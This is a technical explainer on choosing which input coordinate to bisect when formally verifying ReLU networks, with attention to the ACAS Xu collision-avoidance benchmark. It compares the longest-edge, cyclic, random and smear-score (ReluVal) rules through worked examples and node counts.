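# Choosing which input dimension to bisect when verifying neural networks

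## How bisecting the input proves a property, and what a poor cut costs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's outputs satisfy a stated condition on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this when the inputs are real numbers, because there are infinitely many of them. Much of the interest comes from safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, where one wrong output on an untested input could cause an accident.

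Some verifiers (the programs that attempt such proofs) compute a range that the outputs provably cannot leave. If the range is too wide to settle the question, they cut the input set in two and try again on each half. Each cut halves the interval of one input coordinate, which the verifier has to choose. A good choice can finish the proof at once, but after a poor one the verifier has two problems that are each as hard as the original.

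### The verification problem

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) states the problem as the implication that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Here X is always a box, a set of inputs defined by one interval per coordinate (often called a "hyperrectangle" in the technical literature). A property is a claim about the outputs that must hold for every input in the box, and a counterexample is an input in the box for which the claim fails.

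It helps to express the property as a single number. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding layers to the end of the network. If the property requires a weighted sum of the outputs, c·y, to exceed b, the extra layer computes c·y − b. Conditions joined by "and" become a minimum of such numbers, and conditions joined by "or" become a maximum. From here on, f is the resulting number, and the property holds exactly when the smallest value of f on the box is above zero.

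Finding that smallest value exactly is hard, and Bunel and colleagues note that even deciding whether it is positive is NP-hard. No known algorithm can do so on every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Verifiers therefore start with a lower bound, a number that f provably never falls below on the box, because it takes less computation. A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one leaves it undecided because the true minimum may still be positive. In Liu and colleagues' terms, a verifier that computes one bound and stops is sound, because it reports that a property holds only when it does, but not complete, because it can return "unknown". Cutting the box is a way to resolve these unknown results.

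### The ACAS Xu networks

Most experiments on where to cut use the same family of small networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. *Reluplex* (2017) turned these networks into a verification benchmark. It reports that the system's developers had a lookup table from sensor readings to advice, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified flight hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace it in less than 3 megabytes.

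Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance from the aircraft (the "ownship") to the other aircraft (the "intruder");
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's;
- v_own, the ownship's speed;
- v_int, the intruder's speed.

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees per second. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, in six layers of 50. Two further quantities select which network to use instead of serving as inputs. According to *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, by Sheikhi and Bak, these are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose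 vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. This gives 45 networks, one for each combination.

The benchmark has ten original properties, φ1 to φ10. Property φ1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship, with ρ at least 55,947.691 feet, v_own at least 1,145 feet per second and v_int at most 60. The score for clear of conflict must then be at most 1,500 on all 45 networks. In the one-number form, f is 1,500 minus that score. Property φ3 covers an intruder straight ahead and closing in, with ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, θ within 0.06 radians of zero, ψ at least 3.10 radians and both aircraft fast. Clear of conflict must not have the lowest score, so at least one of the other four scores must be lower. This is an "or" condition, so f is the largest of four differences. Property φ7 states that one network, used when vertical separation is large,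 never advises a strong turn. Its input box is very large, covering every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet.

These properties differ greatly in difficulty. *Reluplex* reports that proving φ3 on all 42 networks to which it applies took about 8 hours of total computing time. Proving φ1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours, and four more networks timed out. The only network tested for φ7 also timed out. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that teams entered. Each instance in that competition consists of one network, one property and a time limit.

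### The bisection loop

The verifier keeps a list of open boxes, which at the start contains only the original one. It then repeats four steps.

1. Take a box from the list and compute a lower bound for f on it.
2. If the bound is positive, accept the box and forget it.
3. Otherwise, evaluate the network itself at one or more points of the box. If f is zero or negative at any of them, stop: that point is a counterexample.
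4. If no counterexample turns up, choose a coordinate, cut its interval at the midpoint, and put the two halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the accepted boxes together cover the original one, and the property holds.

This is a form of branch-and-bound, a general optimization method. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cut. An input split bisects the box along a coordinate, as above. A neuron split leaves the box whole and considers two cases, one where a chosen neuron's input is nonnegative and one where it is nonpositive. An input split changes only one end of one interval in each half, as Bunel and colleagues point out, and the verifier can then easily recompute tighter bounds for every layer. But according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the number of boxes can grow exponentially with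 the number of inputs, which rules out input splitting for images. The method can easily handle five inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

The boxes produced by the loop form a search tree. Each box is a node, the original box is the root, and every cut gives a node two children. A node's depth is the number of cuts that led to it. If the proof succeeds with n accepted boxes, the tree has 2n − 1 nodes.

Verifiers differ in how they carry out steps 1 and 3. In step 3, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tests the middle point of each box by default, while Bunel and colleagues sample random points or try the point where the bound reaches its minimum. In step 1, Bunel and colleagues take the open box with the lowest bound, while *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) follows one branch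 of the tree to its end before starting the next. For a true property, this order doesn't change the size of the tree if the bound and the choice of coordinate depend only on the current box, because the verifier must eventually visit every node. The order matters a lot for a false property, because the run ends at the first counterexample and the verifier may find one early by luck. Node counts on true properties are therefore better evidence for comparing rules for choosing a coordinate.

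### Why the bounds are loose, and why smaller boxes help

The crudest way to bound a network is interval arithmetic, which propagates the input intervals through the layers one operation at a time. Wang and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a toy network that computes a steering angle from the distance x and approach angle y of an intruder. With x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], one neuron computes 2x + 3y and another x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, so it gives [0, 22] for the output, which is inconclusive because the upper bound exceeds 20. But the output can't reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second reaches 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1.

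Bisecting the interval of y and repeating the arithmetic narrows the output range to [2, 20], which proves the property. Bisecting x instead gives [1, 21], which does not, so even in a network this small, the choice of dimension can determine whether one cut is enough.

A better bounding method makes both cuts unnecessary here. If the verifier carries the expressions 2x + 3y and x + y forward instead of their ranges, the output becomes x + 2y, whose range is exactly [6, 16]. This works as long as every operation is linear. In the networks considered here, the only nonlinear part is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0).

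Suppose z always lies between l and u on a given box. If l is zero or more, the neuron outputs z. If u is zero or less, it outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can represent it exactly as a linear function. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and no single linear expression describes it on the whole box.

The verifier then uses a relaxation, a simpler and looser description of the network from which it can compute bounds quickly. The tightest convex relaxation of a single unstable neuron, which Bunel and colleagues use, confines the neuron's output r to a triangle where r is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Optimizing over all these triangles together requires a linear programming solver. Faster methods keep just one line below each neuron and one above. ReluVal,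 the verifier of Wang and colleagues, uses the constant 0 as the lower line for an unstable neuron.

With one line on each side, the lines combine into a single linear function a·x + c that lies below f on the whole box. Its minimum over the box is easy to find, since each coordinate takes whichever end of its interval gives the lower value. For a box with centre m and half-widths ε, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this minimum equivalent to a·m − |a|·ε + c, where |a| contains the absolute value of each coefficient.

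The relaxation error is the gap between this computed bound and the true minimum on the box. If all neurons are stable, f is linear on the box and the error is zero, as Rubies-Royo and colleagues observe; they trace the looseness of the bounds to the unstable neurons. Shrinking the box narrows the intervals [l, u], which tightens the triangles and makes some neurons stable. Tighter bounds in one layer also tighten those in the next. Bunel and colleagues shrank boxes step by step around the point where f is smallest, on a shallow network and on a deeper ACAS network. The lower bound rose as the boxes shrank, and it rose considerably more when they recomputed every neuron's interval at each size than when they kept the old intervals and changed only the box. The difference was larger on the ACAS network.

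Wang and colleagues show that dividing every coordinate's interval into N equal pieces limits the excess width of the output range computed by interval arithmetic to at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant of the network that limits how fast its computed output range can widen with the box. Their linear method is never looser than interval arithmetic. So if the true minimum is above zero, the loop is guaranteed to terminate as long as it keeps cutting every coordinate. It can be slow when the margin is small. Bunel and colleagues found that properties that hold or fail by a narrow margin were much harder to settle than the rest.

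With five inputs, cutting each coordinate into N pieces produces N^5 boxes, so halving the guaranteed error takes 32 boxes and quartering it takes 1,024. The formula assumes that every coordinate needs cutting equally finely. A selection rule is useful because it can find the coordinates along which a particular box does not need to be cut.

### What a run costs

Total time is the number of nodes times the average time per node, which includes bounding the box and, unless the verifier accepts the box, choosing a cut. A designer can allow more time for either step in the hope of getting a smaller tree.

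Bunel and colleagues measured this trade-off on 20 ACAS properties. Planet, an earlier verifier that splits neurons, took 1.5 milliseconds per node. Their basic bisecting verifier, which always cuts the longest edge of the box, took 2.11 seconds, over a thousand times as long, because it solves a series of linear programs in every box to refine the neurons' intervals. The extra time per node was worthwhile on these networks because the tighter bounds kept the tree far smaller. They then replaced the longest-edge rule with a more careful one, without changing the bounding. The number of nodes fell by about a factor of ten, while the time per node fell only slightly, to 1.81 seconds.

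That setting favoured a careful rule, because almost any rule is fast compared with two seconds of linear programming. If bounding a box instead takes 1 millisecond and choosing a cut takes 10, the average time per node rises from 1 millisecond to about 6, since about half of the nodes in a finished tree are accepted boxes that need no cut. The rule then has to shrink the tree roughly sixfold before it saves any time.

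Poor cuts multiply the work. If a cut doesn't tighten the bounds, each half needs as much work as the parent did, so the part of the tree below it doubles. Ten such cuts on every path multiply the work by 1,024. In practice even a poor cut usually helps a little, so the increase is smaller but still noticeable. On φ3, Rubies-Royo and colleagues ran the same bounding method with two selection rules, and one produced 464 nodes while the other produced 164.

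### A three-input example

A function small enough to check by hand shows where the waste comes from. Let

f = 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 + 2 ReLU(x3) − x3,

with x1 in [−3, 3], x2 in [−1, 1] and x3 in [−0.9, 0.9]. The property to prove is f > 0. This is a genuine ReLU network with one hidden layer, since neurons that stay nonnegative on the box, such as ReLU(x1 + 3), can carry the linear terms. Only the neuron ReLU(x3) is unstable.

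The property is true. The last two terms, 2 ReLU(x3) − x3, equal the absolute value of x3, which is smallest at x3 = 0. The other terms are smallest at x1 = −3 and x2 = −1. The true minimum is therefore 3.8 − 0.3 − 3 + 0 = 0.5.

A verifier that bounds an unstable ReLU from below by 0, as ReluVal does, gets the lower bound 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 − x3 for f. The minimum of this bound on the box is 3.8 − 0.3 − 3 − 0.9 = −0.4. The relaxation error is 0.9, and the verifier cannot prove the property at the root. No counterexample exists either, so it must bisect one of the three coordinates.

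| Coordinate cut | Bound on the lower half | Bound on the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| x2 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cutting x3 first completes the proof in 3 nodes. The ReLU is exactly 0 on the half where x3 is at most 0 and exactly x3 on the other half, so the neuron is stable on both and both bounds equal the true minimum. Cutting x2 first proves the property on the upper half, but the bound on the lower half is no tighter than at the root. If the verifier then cuts x3 on the lower half, it finishes with 5 nodes. Cutting x1 first proves the property on neither half, so both need a cut of x3 and the tree grows to 7 nodes.

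A verifier that cut only x1 and x2 would never finish. The bound of −0.4 comes from the corner x1 = −3, x2 = −1, x3 = 0.9, where f is actually 1.4. Some box always contains that corner, however finely the verifier cuts x1 and x2, and the bound on that box is still −0.4. Cutting these coordinates removes no relaxation error because f is linear in both, and the linear bound already represents them exactly.

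The same reasoning applies to larger networks. A linear function on a box takes its minimum at a corner, and every cut leaves that corner in one of the halves. The bound on the worse half can improve only if the cut changes the linear function by altering the relaxation of some unstable neuron. Real networks are harder because a neuron's input typically mixes all the coordinates, so one cut rarely makes the neuron stable. In the example, by contrast, the midpoint of x3 falls exactly on the kink of the ReLU.

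The value of −0.4 also depends on the choice of lower line. The triangle relaxation, which requires both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x3, gives 0.5 at the root, so no cut is needed. A single lower line of slope one half gives the same result, because 2 · ½ · x3 − x3 is zero everywhere. A tighter relaxation can therefore remove the need for a cut. On networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, however, even the tighter relaxations leave some error, so the verifier still has to choose a coordinate to bisect.

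## Cutting the longest edge

The longest-edge rule is the simplest way to choose a coordinate: it bisects the one with the widest interval in the box. If coordinate j runs from l_j to u_j, the rule picks the j with the largest u_j − l_j. *Closing the Loop* lists the rule as "BaBLL" (for "longest length") and says it takes little computation but ignores how the network depends on each input.

Finding the widest of d intervals takes d − 1 comparisons, which is four for an ACAS Xu box. The verifier doesn't have to evaluate or bound the network to choose.

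### Every side keeps shrinking

The rule also guarantees that every side of the box eventually becomes shorter than any chosen length e. If all d coordinates start with width w, each side needs about log2(w/e) halvings, and the rule never cuts a side that is already shorter than e while a longer one remains. All sides are therefore shorter than e after about d·log2(w/e) cuts along any path of the search tree. For example, shrinking five sides to an eighth of their original width takes 15 cuts. If the sides start with different widths w_j, the total is about the sum of log2(w_j/e) over the coordinates.

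The search ends if the true minimum of f is above zero and the verifier keeps cutting every coordinate. The longest-edge rule also limits the length of every path. Let m be the margin by which the minimum exceeds zero. Wang and colleagues' limit on the error of interval arithmetic implies that the lower bound on a box with sides of length e is at least m − 2Le, where L is a constant of the network. This is positive once e is below m/(2L), so no path can be longer than about d·log2(2Lw/m) cuts. Halving the margin adds at most one cut per coordinate to this limit.

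Boetius, Leue and Sutter give a more general version of this argument in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). Their verifier computes the probability that a random input satisfies a property, but bisects boxes in the same way. They require the computed upper and lower bounds to converge as the box shrinks to a point, and prove that this holds for CROWN, a widely used method that bounds each neuron with one line above and one below. They also require the selection rule to keep shortening every side, and prove that the longest-edge rule does.

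Some cleverer rules lack this second property. A rule that always cuts the coordinate with the best estimated improvement may never cut another coordinate. Boetius and colleagues found that their verifier performed best with such a rule, a form of lookahead, but their completeness proof doesn't cover it. They therefore use the longest edge for every k-th cut on a path and lookahead for the rest. This restores the guarantee, with paths at most about k times as long, and they report performance comparable to lookahead alone.

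If the margin is zero, however, the loop can run forever, whichever coordinates it cuts. Suppose we lower the constant in the three-input example from 3.8 to 3.3. The minimum of f is now exactly 0, so the property f > 0 is false, but only at the point x1 = −3, x2 = −1, x3 = 0. Any box containing this point has a lower bound of zero or less, so the verifier can never accept it. Testing the centre of each box won't find the counterexample either, because the point always lies on the boundary of its box.

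This problem disappears if f is clearly negative somewhere. The violating inputs then fill a small region, and the centre of some box will land in it as long as the verifier eventually processes every open box.

Boetius and colleagues exclude the zero case by assumption. They consider this a mild restriction, because one can always require the quantity to exceed a tiny ε instead of zero. The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues searches for the minimum and stops when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within ε of each other. It always stops if the bounds converge, but if zero lies between them, the property is still undecided. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, state that their input-splitting verifier is not complete.

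### Nineteen nodes for a three-node proof

The search is guaranteed to end, but not to end soon. In the original three-input example, the widths are 6 for x1, 2 for x2 and 1.8 for x3. The only useful cut is on x3, but the longest-edge rule cuts x3 last because it is the narrowest coordinate.

| Depth | Boxes | Accepted | Widths (x1, x2, x3) | Next cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6, 2, 1.8 | x1 |
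| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3, 2, 1.8 | x1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5, 2, 1.8 | x2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5, 1, 1.8 | x3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.5, 1, 0.9 | none |

The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 19 nodes, while cutting x3 at the root takes only 3. The verifier makes nine cuts, three on each coordinate. The six on x1 and x2 are wasted, because cutting x3 at the root would have dealt with every region they let the verifier accept early. Those regions are four boxes: one where x1 is at least 1.5, with a bound of 0.05, and three where x2 is at least 0, with bounds of 2.6 or more. The wasted cuts also leave three open boxes, so the verifier has to cut x3 three times instead of once.

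The waste grows quickly with the number of inputs. Take five inputs of equal width, and suppose the proof requires halving one of them three times, while cutting the others doesn't help. Cutting only that input produces 8 boxes. The longest-edge rule cuts all five inputs in turn, so the third useful cut is between the 11th and the 15th on each path, which produces between 2,048 and 32,768 boxes.

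### The choice depends on the units

Widths are comparable only if the inputs share a unit, and often they don't. If we record x3 in units ten times smaller, its interval becomes [−9, 9] and its coefficients shrink by a factor of ten. The function is the same, but x3 is now the widest coordinate, and the longest-edge rule finishes in 3 nodes. If we rescale x1 instead, its width becomes 60. The rule then cuts x1 five times, x2 once and x1 a sixth time before it cuts x3, and the tree grows to 221 nodes.

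The ACAS Xu inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second. The networks take scaled inputs, computed by subtracting a fixed mean from each input and dividing by a fixed range, according to *Examples* in the documentation of DNNV, a toolkit for running verifiers. Only the division changes the widths. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* gives the same constants for the networks used in the verification competition. For property φ3, with the intruder straight ahead and closing in, the widths are as follows.

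| Input | Interval | Raw width | Divided by | Scaled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 300 | 60,261 | 0.0050 |
| θ (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.12 | 2π | 0.0191 |
| ψ (radians) | 3.10 to 3.141593 | 0.0416 | 2π | 0.0066 |
| v_own (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 220 | 1,100 | 0.2 |
| v_int (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 240 | 1,200 | 0.2 |

In raw units, distance is the widest input, so the rule cuts it first. After scaling, distance is the narrowest of the five inputs and the two speeds tie for widest, so the first cut depends on how the program breaks ties.

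The effect extends well beyond the first cut. In raw units, the rule makes 34 cuts to the distance and the speeds on every path before it cuts either angle. A tree that reached this depth everywhere would have about 17 billion boxes. Stating the angles in degrees would reduce the 34 cuts to 17. In scaled units, the first eight cuts on every path go to the speeds, and the distance is not cut until the sixteenth. A balanced tree as large as those that Rubies-Royo and colleagues reported for φ3 is at most about eight levels deep. If the longest-edge rule built a tree of that size and shape, it would cut only the speeds.

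Property φ1, where the intruder is distant and slow, shows the same reversal. Distance is widest in raw units, at about 4,800 feet. The property leaves both angles unrestricted, so after scaling the angles are widest, at 1 each, while distance falls to 0.08.

Scaled widths are the more sensible default because they have a consistent meaning, roughly the share of an input's full range that the box covers. But a box can cover a fifth of the possible speeds even where speed has little influence on the output. The scaling is also only a convention. The MathWorks example converts networks to the competition's scaling by folding the constants into the first layer's weights and biases. This input conversion doesn't change the function, and a linear bounding method gives the same bounds on corresponding boxes, apart from rounding, but the longest-edge rule can still build a completely different tree.

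This problem is worse for networks that take different kinds of input. Boetius and colleagues verify fairness properties of networks whose inputs can include whole numbers, such as age, and 0-or-1 indicators for categories, such as gender. If age is in years, a range of several decades is wider than an indicator's, so the rule cuts age down to about a year before it separates the categories, even if the property is about the categories.

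### Random and cyclic order

Two simpler baselines ignore the widths. One, cyclic order, cuts the coordinates repeatedly in a fixed sequence. Every d cuts halve every side, so the search ends under the same conditions as with the longest edge. If the widths are very unequal, cyclic order can take longer to bring all sides below a given length, since it cuts narrow sides as often as wide ones. Its advantage is that units don't affect it. On φ3, it cuts every input once within the first five levels, whatever the scaling.

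In the three-input example, the order x1, x2, x3 needs 11 nodes, and an order that starts with x3 needs 3. Any cyclic order therefore needs fewer nodes than the longest-edge rule, which needs 19. The example is unfavorable to the longest-edge rule because the widest coordinate never needs cutting.

Random order picks a coordinate independently for each box, with equal chances. Unlike cyclic order, it can fail to finish when there are three or more inputs. In the example, suppose a small box near x1 = −3 and x2 = −1 still has the full interval for x3. Cutting x3 settles the box, but cutting x1 or x2 leaves two open boxes with the same problem. Each open box therefore leaves 4/3 open boxes on average, and their number tends to grow. By the standard formula for such branching processes, the verifier has a one-half chance of never finishing with that box. Any single path will almost certainly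 reach a cut of x3, but cuts of x1 and x2 create new paths faster than cuts of x3 close them. A random rule can still serve as a baseline in experiments if it has a time limit or makes an occasional longest-edge cut.

### Where verifiers have used it

Cutting the longest edge is a common starting point for verifiers that split inputs, as it was for Bunel and colleagues. ZoPE, a verifier from 2021, also bisects the input dimension with the largest range. It bounds the network with zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope.

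Kern and colleagues ran ZoPE on properties φ1 to φ4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using a single thread and a limit of 60 seconds per instance. ZoPE settled 176 of the 180 instances in a total of 206 seconds. Under the same limits, nnenum, which had the best ACAS Xu score in the 2021 verification competition, settled 175 in 1,048 seconds. This shows that a verifier can be competitive on five inputs despite such a crude rule. It isn't evidence that the rule is good, because the two tools differ in much more than where they cut. Kern and colleagues consider the width of an interval a poor estimate of how much relaxation error an input causes, and they replaced the rule in their own tool.

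Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex verifier, uses input cuts for a different purpose, which is to divide a problem among many processors. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes this mode, called Split-and-Conquer. A complete solver, which can also split neurons, works on each part under a time limit. If it runs out of time, Marabou partitions that part further and gives the new pieces a longer limit. Marabou can partition a problem by cutting the range of an input, and Wu and colleagues call the largest range the "obvious" choice. Because the underlying solver is complete, a bad cut slows verification but does not prevent a proof.

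A cut that makes only one part easier is a particular problem here. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one cut gives two parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. The total work is the same, but with two processors the second cut finishes in about half the time. They also observed that many cuts leave at least one part about as hard as the original problem, or harder. Interval width does not predict either outcome.

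An earlier version of Marabou chose the input by repeatedly sampling the network, which Wu and colleagues say adds considerable overhead. They report that both this method and choosing the input with the largest range work reasonably well on problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Neither works well on networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs, such as those that process images, because narrowing a single input rarely makes a neuron stable. For those networks, Wu and colleagues partition on the neurons instead.

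## Smear scores and ReluVal's influence analysis

A wide input interval only slightly loosens the output bounds if the output barely depends on that input. The smear score therefore multiplies each input's width by a bound on how steeply the output can change along it, and the verifier bisects the input with the highest score. Wang and colleagues use this rule in ReluVal and call it "influence analysis".

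### From slopes to scores

The score follows from the mean value theorem. For a smooth function of one variable, the change between two points equals the distance between them times the slope at some point in between. With several inputs, each coordinate contributes one such product. Let w_j be the width of the box in coordinate j, and let G_j be a number that the slope of f in that coordinate never exceeds in size anywhere on the box. Any two points x and y in the box then satisfy

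|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ G_1·w_1 + G_2·w_2 + … + G_d·w_d.

The inequality still holds even though a ReLU network has no slope at its kinks. The straight line from x to y passes through finitely many regions where f is linear, and the bounds G_j apply in each.

The smear score of coordinate j is its term in this sum, s_j = G_j·w_j. Bisecting the coordinate halves w_j, which reduces the sum by at least s_j/2 in each half. Bisecting the coordinate with the highest score therefore gives the largest guaranteed reduction in this limit on the output's range.

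The score also does not depend on the units of the inputs, because rescaling an input changes its width and its slope by reciprocal factors. On φ3, the smear rule therefore makes the same choices for raw and scaled inputs, apart from rounding and ties.

The choice of dimension can depend on which output the verifier scores. Rubies-Royo and colleagues describe a version for networks with several outputs, where G_j bounds the slope of every output. Suppose one output is 5x1 + x2, another is 5x1 − x2, and the property requires the first to exceed the second. Both outputs are steepest in x1, so on a box with equal widths this version cuts x1. But the property depends only on the difference between the outputs, 2x2, which doesn't involve x1. Scoring f, the single number that expresses the property, avoids this mistake.

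The rule predates neural network verification. Kearfott and Novoa (1990) used it in *Algorithm 681 INTBIS, a Portable Interval Newton/Bisection Package*, a program that finds all roots of a system of equations inside a box. They bisected the coordinate along which the functions change most rapidly, and noted that this choice "introduces an implicit scaling". Kearfott later reported that it works better than bisecting the coordinate with the largest unscaled width.

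Global optimization, which searches a box for the minimum of a function, requires the same choice. *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization* (Csendes and Ratz, 1997) constructs a two-variable test function on which the rules differ clearly. Both variables have intervals of width 2 and enter through terms of the same shape, but the terms in x1 carry a factor of 0.1, so the smear score of x2 is ten times that of x1. After ten steps, the longest-edge rule had not eliminated any part of the box, while the smear rule and a closely related rule had eliminated the most.

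In *Interval Analysis*, Csendes (2007) summarizes tests of five rules on a wide range of problems. He reports that the smear rule was usually the best and that its advantage over the longest-edge rule was larger on harder problems. Because the results varied, he recommends testing every rule on one's own problems. The tests are only indirect evidence about networks, because the test functions were ordinary formulas with a few variables.

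### How ReluVal bounds the slopes

G_j is the difficult part of the score because a network's slope changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off. ReluVal bounds G_j with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The forward pass bounds the output by carrying a lower and an upper linear expression for every neuron. In the first layer the two are identical. In later layers, the verifier forms a neuron's lower expression by multiplying each positive weight by the incoming lower expression and each negative weight by the incoming upper one. At each ReLU, it computes the smallest value of the lower expression on the box and the largest value of the upper one. It also stores a mask, an interval containing the slopes that the ReLU can have. There are three cases.

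- If the upper expression is never positive, both expressions become 0 and the mask is [0, 0].
- If the lower expression is never negative, both expressions stay as they are and the mask is [1, 1].
- Otherwise ReluVal treats the neuron as unstable, and the mask is [0, 1]. The lower expression becomes 0. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the upper expression survives only if it is nonnegative on the whole box. If not, its largest value replaces it as a constant.

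The backward pass applies the chain rule with intervals instead of numbers. It starts with the weights of the last layer, which are the slopes of f with respect to the last hidden neurons' outputs. At each layer, it multiplies these slopes by the masks and then by the layer's weights, and adds up the results to get the slopes with respect to the layer before. At the inputs, this gives an interval [g_low, g_up] for each coordinate j, containing every slope f can have with respect to that coordinate on the box. G_j is the larger of |g_low| and |g_up|.

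This adds little computation per box. With five inputs, the forward pass carries twelve coefficients per neuron: five slopes and a constant for each of the two expressions. The backward pass for a single f carries only two numbers per neuron, and the masks are already in memory.

### A two-layer network by hand

Consider a network with inputs x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0, 2], and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Write n1 to n4 for the inputs of the four neurons and r1 to r4 for their outputs, so that r1 = ReLU(n1) and so on. The network computes

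n1 = 3 − x1 − x2 and n2 = x2 − x1 − 1 in the first layer,

n3 = r1 − 2 r2 and n4 = r1 + r2 in the second,

and f = 3.5 + r3 − r4.

The property to verify is f > 0. The true minimum of f is 1.5, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 2. The forward pass gives the following.

| Neuron | Lower expression | Upper expression | Range | Mask | Bounds on the ReLU's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 3 − x1 − x2 | 3 − x1 − x2 | 0 to 3 | [1, 1] | 3 − x1 − x2 for both |
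| n2 | x2 − x1 − 1 | x2 − x1 − 1 | −2 to 1 | [0, 1] | 0 and 1 |
| n3 | 1 − x1 − x2 | 3 − x1 − x2 | −2 to 3 | [0, 1] | 0 and 3 − x1 − x2 |
| n4 | 3 − x1 − x2 | 4 − x1 − x2 | 0 to 4 | [1, 1] | 3 − x1 − x2 and 4 − x1 − x2 |

The lower expression for f uses the lower bound on r3 and the upper bound on r4. It is 3.5 + 0 − (4 − x1 − x2), or x1 + x2 − 0.5, and its minimum on the box is −0.5. The verifier can't prove the property at the root, so it runs the backward pass.

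1. The slope of f is 1 in r3 and −1 in r4. Multiplying by the masks gives [0, 1] for n3 and [−1, −1] for n4.
2. r1 enters both n3 and n4 with weight 1, so its slope lies in [0, 1] + [−1, −1] = [−1, 0]. r2 enters n3 with weight −2 and n4 with weight 1, so its slope lies in [−2, 0] + [−1, −1] = [−3, −1].
3. Multiplying by the first layer's masks gives [−1, 0] for n1 and [−3, 0] for n2.
4. x1 enters both neurons with weight −1, so its slope lies in [0, 1] + [0, 3] = [0, 4]. x2 enters n1 with weight −1 and n2 with weight 1, so its slope lies in [0, 1] + [−3, 0] = [−3, 1].

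The score of x1 is 4 × 1 = 4 and the score of x2 is 3 × 2 = 6, so ReluVal bisects x2 at 1. On the half where x2 is at most 1, n2 is never positive, so r2 is 0. The two second-layer neurons then cancel, and the bound is 3.5. On the other half the bound is 0.5. The proof takes 3 nodes.

### The printed algorithm leaves out the magnitude

Wang and colleagues define the score with the magnitude of the gradient, as above, but their pseudocode for the selection step (Algorithm 3) multiplies the width by g_up alone. The two versions differ when a coordinate's steepest slope is negative.

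In the two-layer network, Algorithm 3 as printed gives x1 a score of 4 × 1 = 4 and x2 a score of 1 × 2 = 2, because it ignores the slope of −3. It therefore cuts x1. The half with x1 above 0.5 gets a bound of 0.5, but the other half stays at −0.5. In that half both scores are 2, and the algorithm keeps the first coordinate in a tie, so it cuts x1 again. The resulting quarters have bounds of −0.5 and 0. Neither quarter is verified, so it then cuts x2 in each. The tree has 9 nodes instead of 3.

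The printed line is probably a mistake. Liu and colleagues reimplemented ReluVal for their survey, and their version takes the larger of the two magnitudes. Anyone who implements the rule from the paper should follow the formula.

### Seven nodes on the three-input example

In the running example, f = 3.8 + 0.1 x1 + 3 x2 + 2 ReLU(x3) − x3, the slopes in x1 and x2 are constant. The one unstable neuron has mask [0, 1], so the slope in x3 lies in 2·[0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 1].

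| Coordinate | Slope interval | Width | Smear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | [0.1, 0.1] | 6 | 0.6 |
| x2 | [3, 3] | 2 | 6 |
| x3 | [−1, 1] | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The rule cuts x2 first. The upper half has a bound of 2.6, so the verifier accepts it, but the lower half stays at −0.4. In the lower half, the score of x2 falls to 3 but is still the highest, so the rule cuts x2 again. One quarter gets a bound of 1.1, and the other, with x2 between −1 and −0.5, still has a bound of −0.4. In that second quarter, the score of x2 is 1.5, below the 1.8 of x3, so the rule cuts x3, and both pieces get a bound of 0.5.

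The tree has 7 nodes, compared with 19 for the longest-edge rule, because the score is correctly low for x1, which is wide but has almost no effect on f. A tree of 3 nodes would suffice, but the rule adds nodes by bisecting x2, because f is steep in that dimension.

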